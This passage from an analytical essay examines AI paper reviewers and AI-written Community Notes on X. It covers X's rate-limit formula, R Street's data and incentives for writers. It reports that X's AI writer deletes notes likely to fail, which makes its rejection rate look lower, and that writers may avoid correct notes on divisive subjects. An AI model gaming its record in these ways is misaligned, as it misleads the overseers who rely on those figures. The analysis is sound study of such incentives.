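The same is true of combining reviewers. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, almost 12 percentage points more than the best single model. Combining them is useful if each model notices different things, but adding even a poor model can't reduce recall. The user would also have to read the false alarms from all six.

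Reviewer3 did much better on a different test, of whether reviewers wrote more comments on weaker papers. Nguyen and colleagues paired successful papers with unsuccessful ones, judging success by citations, awards and review scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, and Reviewer3 did so in 80%, though it wrote only about 7 comments a paper compared with OpenAIReview's 19. A conference that chose its AI reviewer by recall alone would reject Reviewer3, even though it distinguished weak papers from strong ones almost as well as OpenAIReview.

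Duan and Li tested systems for spotting bad AI-written reviews on 90 examples, of which 28 were bad. The detector with the highest recall, a simple statistical model, caught about 26 of the 28, or 93%. But its overall accuracy was only 32%, which means it also flagged about 59 of the 62 acceptable reviews. Flagging every review would have caught all 28 bad ones and been almost as accurate. Duan and Li's own system caught about 21 of the bad reviews and wrongly flagged about two of the others.

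People who use AI critics notice the false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and showed users 27,587 comments. Users voted on only 690 of them, so the votes may not be typical. They liked 407 and disliked 283. The researchers used a language model to identify the likely reason for each dislike and checked a sample of its labels by hand. About 39% of the disliked comments described problems that didn't exist, 17% were trivial, and 15% were requests for details that the paper could reasonably leave out.

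## AI fact-checkers on X's Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets AI accounts write fewer Community Notes when people reject the ones they write. Community Notes are short corrections with sources, which volunteers have been proposing for misleading posts since 2021. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm places raters on a scale based on their past votes, and X shows the note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

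Since September 2025, X has let AI accounts as well as people propose Community Notes, but only people rate them. This isn't strictly a reward for vindicated dissent, because a note disputes a post rather than a recorded consensus, and raters' votes, not later events, decide whether it succeeds. But AI writers now make over a thousand critical claims a day under this system, and X publishes the ratings.

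### A daily limit that depends on earlier notes

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the system at X, explain its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI account first writes 50 test notes. Software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive and that enough of them resemble notes people have found helpful. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

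After that, an account's daily limit depends on how raters received its earlier notes. If they found $H$ of its notes helpful and $N$ not helpful, and $U$ are undecided, X calculates

$$h=\frac{H-N}{H+N+U}.$$

X calls this the hit rate, but it subtracts rejected notes, so "net hit rate" is more accurate. X works it out for the last 14 days and for the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't suffer for correcting posts that few people saw. The daily limit is then

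$$L=\begin{cases}300h & \text{if } h<0.05\\ 15+700(h-0.05) & \text{if } 0.05\le h<0.10\\ 50+3000(h-0.10) & \text{if } 0.10\le h<0.15\\ 200+6000(h-0.15) & \text{if } 0.15\le h<0.20\\ 500 & \text{if } h\ge 0.20.\end{cases}$$

Below 5%, a better record over the last 20 notes can raise the limit. The limit can't exceed five times the account's average daily output over the past month and normally can't fall below five notes.

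| Net hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful notes per day, minus rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Suppose an account has been writing 50 notes a day, and 500 of its notes from the past 14 days count towards its net hit rate. Raters found 70 helpful and 10 not helpful, and 420 are undecided. The rate is (70 − 10)/500, or 12%, so the account may write 110 notes a day. If raters then reject ten of the undecided notes, the rate drops to 10% and the daily limit falls from 110 to 50. (This assumes that the last 100 notes did no better.)

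### A penalty without money

The limit makes wrong claims costly because an account that writes them loses chances to write more. If a new note has probability $a$ of being found helpful and $b$ of being rejected, and $T$ notes already count, it changes the net hit rate on average by

$$\frac{a-b-h}{T+1}.$$

So a note raises the rate only if $a-b$ is greater than the current rate. An account at 12% harms its record by submitting a note with a 10% chance of success, even if the note has no chance of being rejected. As with the models rewarded for factual precision, the threshold rises as the record improves. Once an account is safely above 20%, a higher rate brings no further benefit, so the account can submit some weaker notes without penalty.

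An account that submits only notes with a 3% chance of being shown can write about nine a day, so it will get one shown roughly every four days. An account whose notes have a 20% chance can get 100 shown a day.

X also lowers an account's limit quickly after several rejections. If raters rejected at least three of the account's last five decided notes, its limit falls to five notes a day, and if they rejected eight of the last ten, it falls to two. An account that has one in nine decided notes rejected would fall to the five-note limit by chance about 1% of the time, and one that has three in ten rejected would do so about 16% of the time.

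An account's daily limit rises again when its notes improve, so it is less final than a permanent bar from a bounty programme. An operator can also get around the limit by running several accounts. This is harder than opening another account on a bug bounty platform, because each account needs its own verified phone number and email address and must write 50 test notes. X's own AI writer uses six accounts, which could have a combined limit of 3,000 notes a day.

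A lower limit also doesn't prevent a single false note from doing damage. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (CJR, 2025) describes a note in which an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

Writers can reduce the penalty by deleting notes before raters reject them. A deleted note still counts in the total, but it adds 0 to the numerator instead of −1. X's writer checks ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters some work but also makes the writer's rejection rate look lower.

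The same writer discards most of its drafts before anyone sees them. In four weeks of June 2026, it produced drafts in about 240,000 cases, submitted notes in about 40,000 of them and got a note shown in about 3,600. Volunteers therefore had to look at only a sixth of the cases, whereas AI-written bug reports went straight to curl's security team. The limit gives writers a reason to filter, but nobody seems to have compared AI writers with and without it. X's engineers also wanted to save raters' time, so they might have filtered anyway.

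### R Street's seven months of data

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) examined public data from September 2025 to March 2026 for R Street, a US think tank that favours limited government. In that period, 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that reached a verdict of helpful or not helpful, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were found helpful.

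The two measures differ so much because most notes never reach a verdict. The share shown is the share that reached a verdict multiplied by the success rate among those notes:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a verdict | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Found helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Shown, among all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |

AI notes were 1.56 times as likely as human ones to reach a verdict, and 1.30 times as likely to succeed once they did. More of their advantage therefore came from reaching a verdict, which might have little to do with how well the AI accounts write. Human contributors can write about any post, but X sends the AI accounts lists of posts on which users have requested a note or otherwise signalled doubt, and such posts probably attract more raters.

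About 22,500 of the undecided notes are by AI accounts. Some had too few ratings. Others had enough, but their support came mostly from one political side, and X's algorithm holds such notes back. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings, which implies that political division held back the other 15,500 or so, almost half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote. Lack of attention appears to play a larger role in X's own figures. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes in June, human and AI combined, had fewer than ten ratings, which in practice is too few for X to show them.

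R Street estimates that if people rated all 7,040 neglected notes, 6,193 would pass, and X would show 37.7% of AI notes instead of 18.0%. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as decided ones. But contributors may skip a note because they don't think it helps, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the real gain would probably be smaller. For the same reason, 88.8% is a poor estimate of the share of AI notes that are good, since it leaves out every note that failed because nobody cared about it.

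When raters marked an AI note as not helpful, their most common reason, given in 50.6% of cases, was that the post didn't need a note. The figure for human notes was 42.4%. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Raters complained less often that AI notes were biased or speculative than that human notes were. The AI accounts' typical fault therefore resembles that of the scanner that reported real bugs to curl as vulnerabilities. R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on ratings that ended in "not needed". Even so, AI notes took 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

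After launching an early AI note writer, Young described plans for "much better filtering for bad notes" in *World's First AI Community Note*. According to R Street, Young added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions, and the results improved. The limit encourages such filtering, although Young may simply have wanted to write better notes.

R Street compared AI and human notes on different posts, so its comparison can't show that an AI account would beat a person on the same post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and adjusted for differences in how many ratings notes received. Miller and colleagues report that the AI writer's notes still did better than the human average after this adjustment. R Street also had no data on whether notes changed how people responded to posts, and some undecided notes may have received a verdict later.

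### X's own writer

The system is already much larger than R Street's figures show. AI accounts wrote about 11% of the notes X showed in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes shown (Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*). DiResta and two colleagues report in *Briefing* (2026) that X itself runs the six accounts that in September wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all the notes X showed.

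Raters found only about 9% of these accounts' notes helpful, counting deleted notes in the total. That is half of R Street's figure for AI accounts in the earlier period. The rate may have fallen because writers run out of good opportunities as they write more, but R Street may have treated deleted notes differently.

A contributor can also have many notes shown despite a modest success rate. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the bot Zesty Walnut Grackle ranked first with 174 helpful notes, but it had written 1,143, so only 15% succeeded. A lower-ranked human contributor had 53 helpful notes out of 69, or 77%.

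R Street concludes from its results that the United States should avoid European-style rules on content moderation, keep the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and stop individual states from regulating AI fact-checking. It argues partly that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI accounts and couldn't afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. But R Street also says that the operators' identities were unknown. X's dominance in September weakens the argument as it applies to today's system, though R Street may have been right about the earlier months. The ratings data also can't show whether regulation would have produced better or worse notes, since R Street didn't compare X with a regulated platform.

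### Agreement in place of truth

Raters vote on whether a note is helpful, and nobody later checks whether it was true. There is good evidence that notes rated helpful are often true. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and professional fact-checkers agreed with notes far more often than they disagreed. CJR found AI notes that described Donald Trump as a former president or private citizen during his second term, and raters kept them from appearing.

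The vaccine study predates AI writers, and it measured how often notes were right, not how many correct notes X failed to show. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research relevant to correct notes that go unshown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Some of those may have lacked ratings, but other researchers found that accurate notes were less likely to succeed on more polarising subjects. In simulations, even a small share of biased raters could stop helpful notes from appearing.

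*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website were a sign of fraud. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement disputed the claim. People and AI accounts wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes passed.

Raters also have a reason to vote with the majority. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that a contributor's rating score rises when their vote matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't, and that new contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. Like the voters who settle Polymarket's disputes, contributors who care about their score have an incentive to vote for the result they expect, though nobody has measured how many contributors do this.

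### Whether writers pick easy targets

The limit can make a correct but unpopular note a bad choice for an AI writer. Suppose the writer is certain that a claim of election fraud is false, but a correction has a 4% chance of passing and a 10% chance of rejection. On average, the note subtracts 0.06 successes from the writer's total, so it lowers the writer's rate even though it is true.

The exemption for notes with fewer than ten ratings adds to this problem. A note on an obscure post that nobody rates is left out of the 14-day calculation, while a note that divides hundreds of raters counts as a failure.

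R Street's results by subject show how large the incentive could be. The limits below come from applying X's formula to the share of AI notes on each subject that were shown. They ignore rejected notes and assume an account writes about only one subject.

| Subject | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Daily limit for the AI account | Notes shown per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% | 146 | 19 |
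| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% | 248 | 39 |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% | 500 | 111 |

On these figures, an account that corrected celebrity gossip would get almost six times as many notes shown as one that corrected claims about wars.

It is much less clear whether AI writers have responded to this incentive. X's writer chooses posts by predicting whether a note on them will pass. On the largest list of posts, its selection model let through 17% and rejected about a quarter of the posts on which a human contributor's note later succeeded. X also trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and any developer can have X evaluate a draft before submitting it. These methods favour notes that people will agree on, but Miller and colleagues don't report how many correct notes on divisive subjects the writer held back.

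AI accounts other than X's own took 64% of their notes from the shortest list, where successful notes are most common. Many had no choice because accounts need a good record to see the longer lists, so the 64% doesn't necessarily show a preference for easy targets.

Some evidence suggests that AI note writers don't just choose easy subjects. AI notes had a bigger relative advantage over human ones on politics than on celebrities, so they didn't get their higher success rate simply by avoiding politics. AI accounts also cover posts that people neglect. In June, 42% of the posts with a successful note had no note proposed by a human. Some developers accept a worse record to work on harder subjects. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes building an AI writer that covers only US politics and expects it to get a low helpfulness rating.

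X could stop counting notes against a writer when raters split along political lines. Writers would then have less reason to avoid writing about elections and wars. But a writer could keep submitting one-sided notes without lowering its limit, as long as raters on its own side liked them enough to prevent a rejection.
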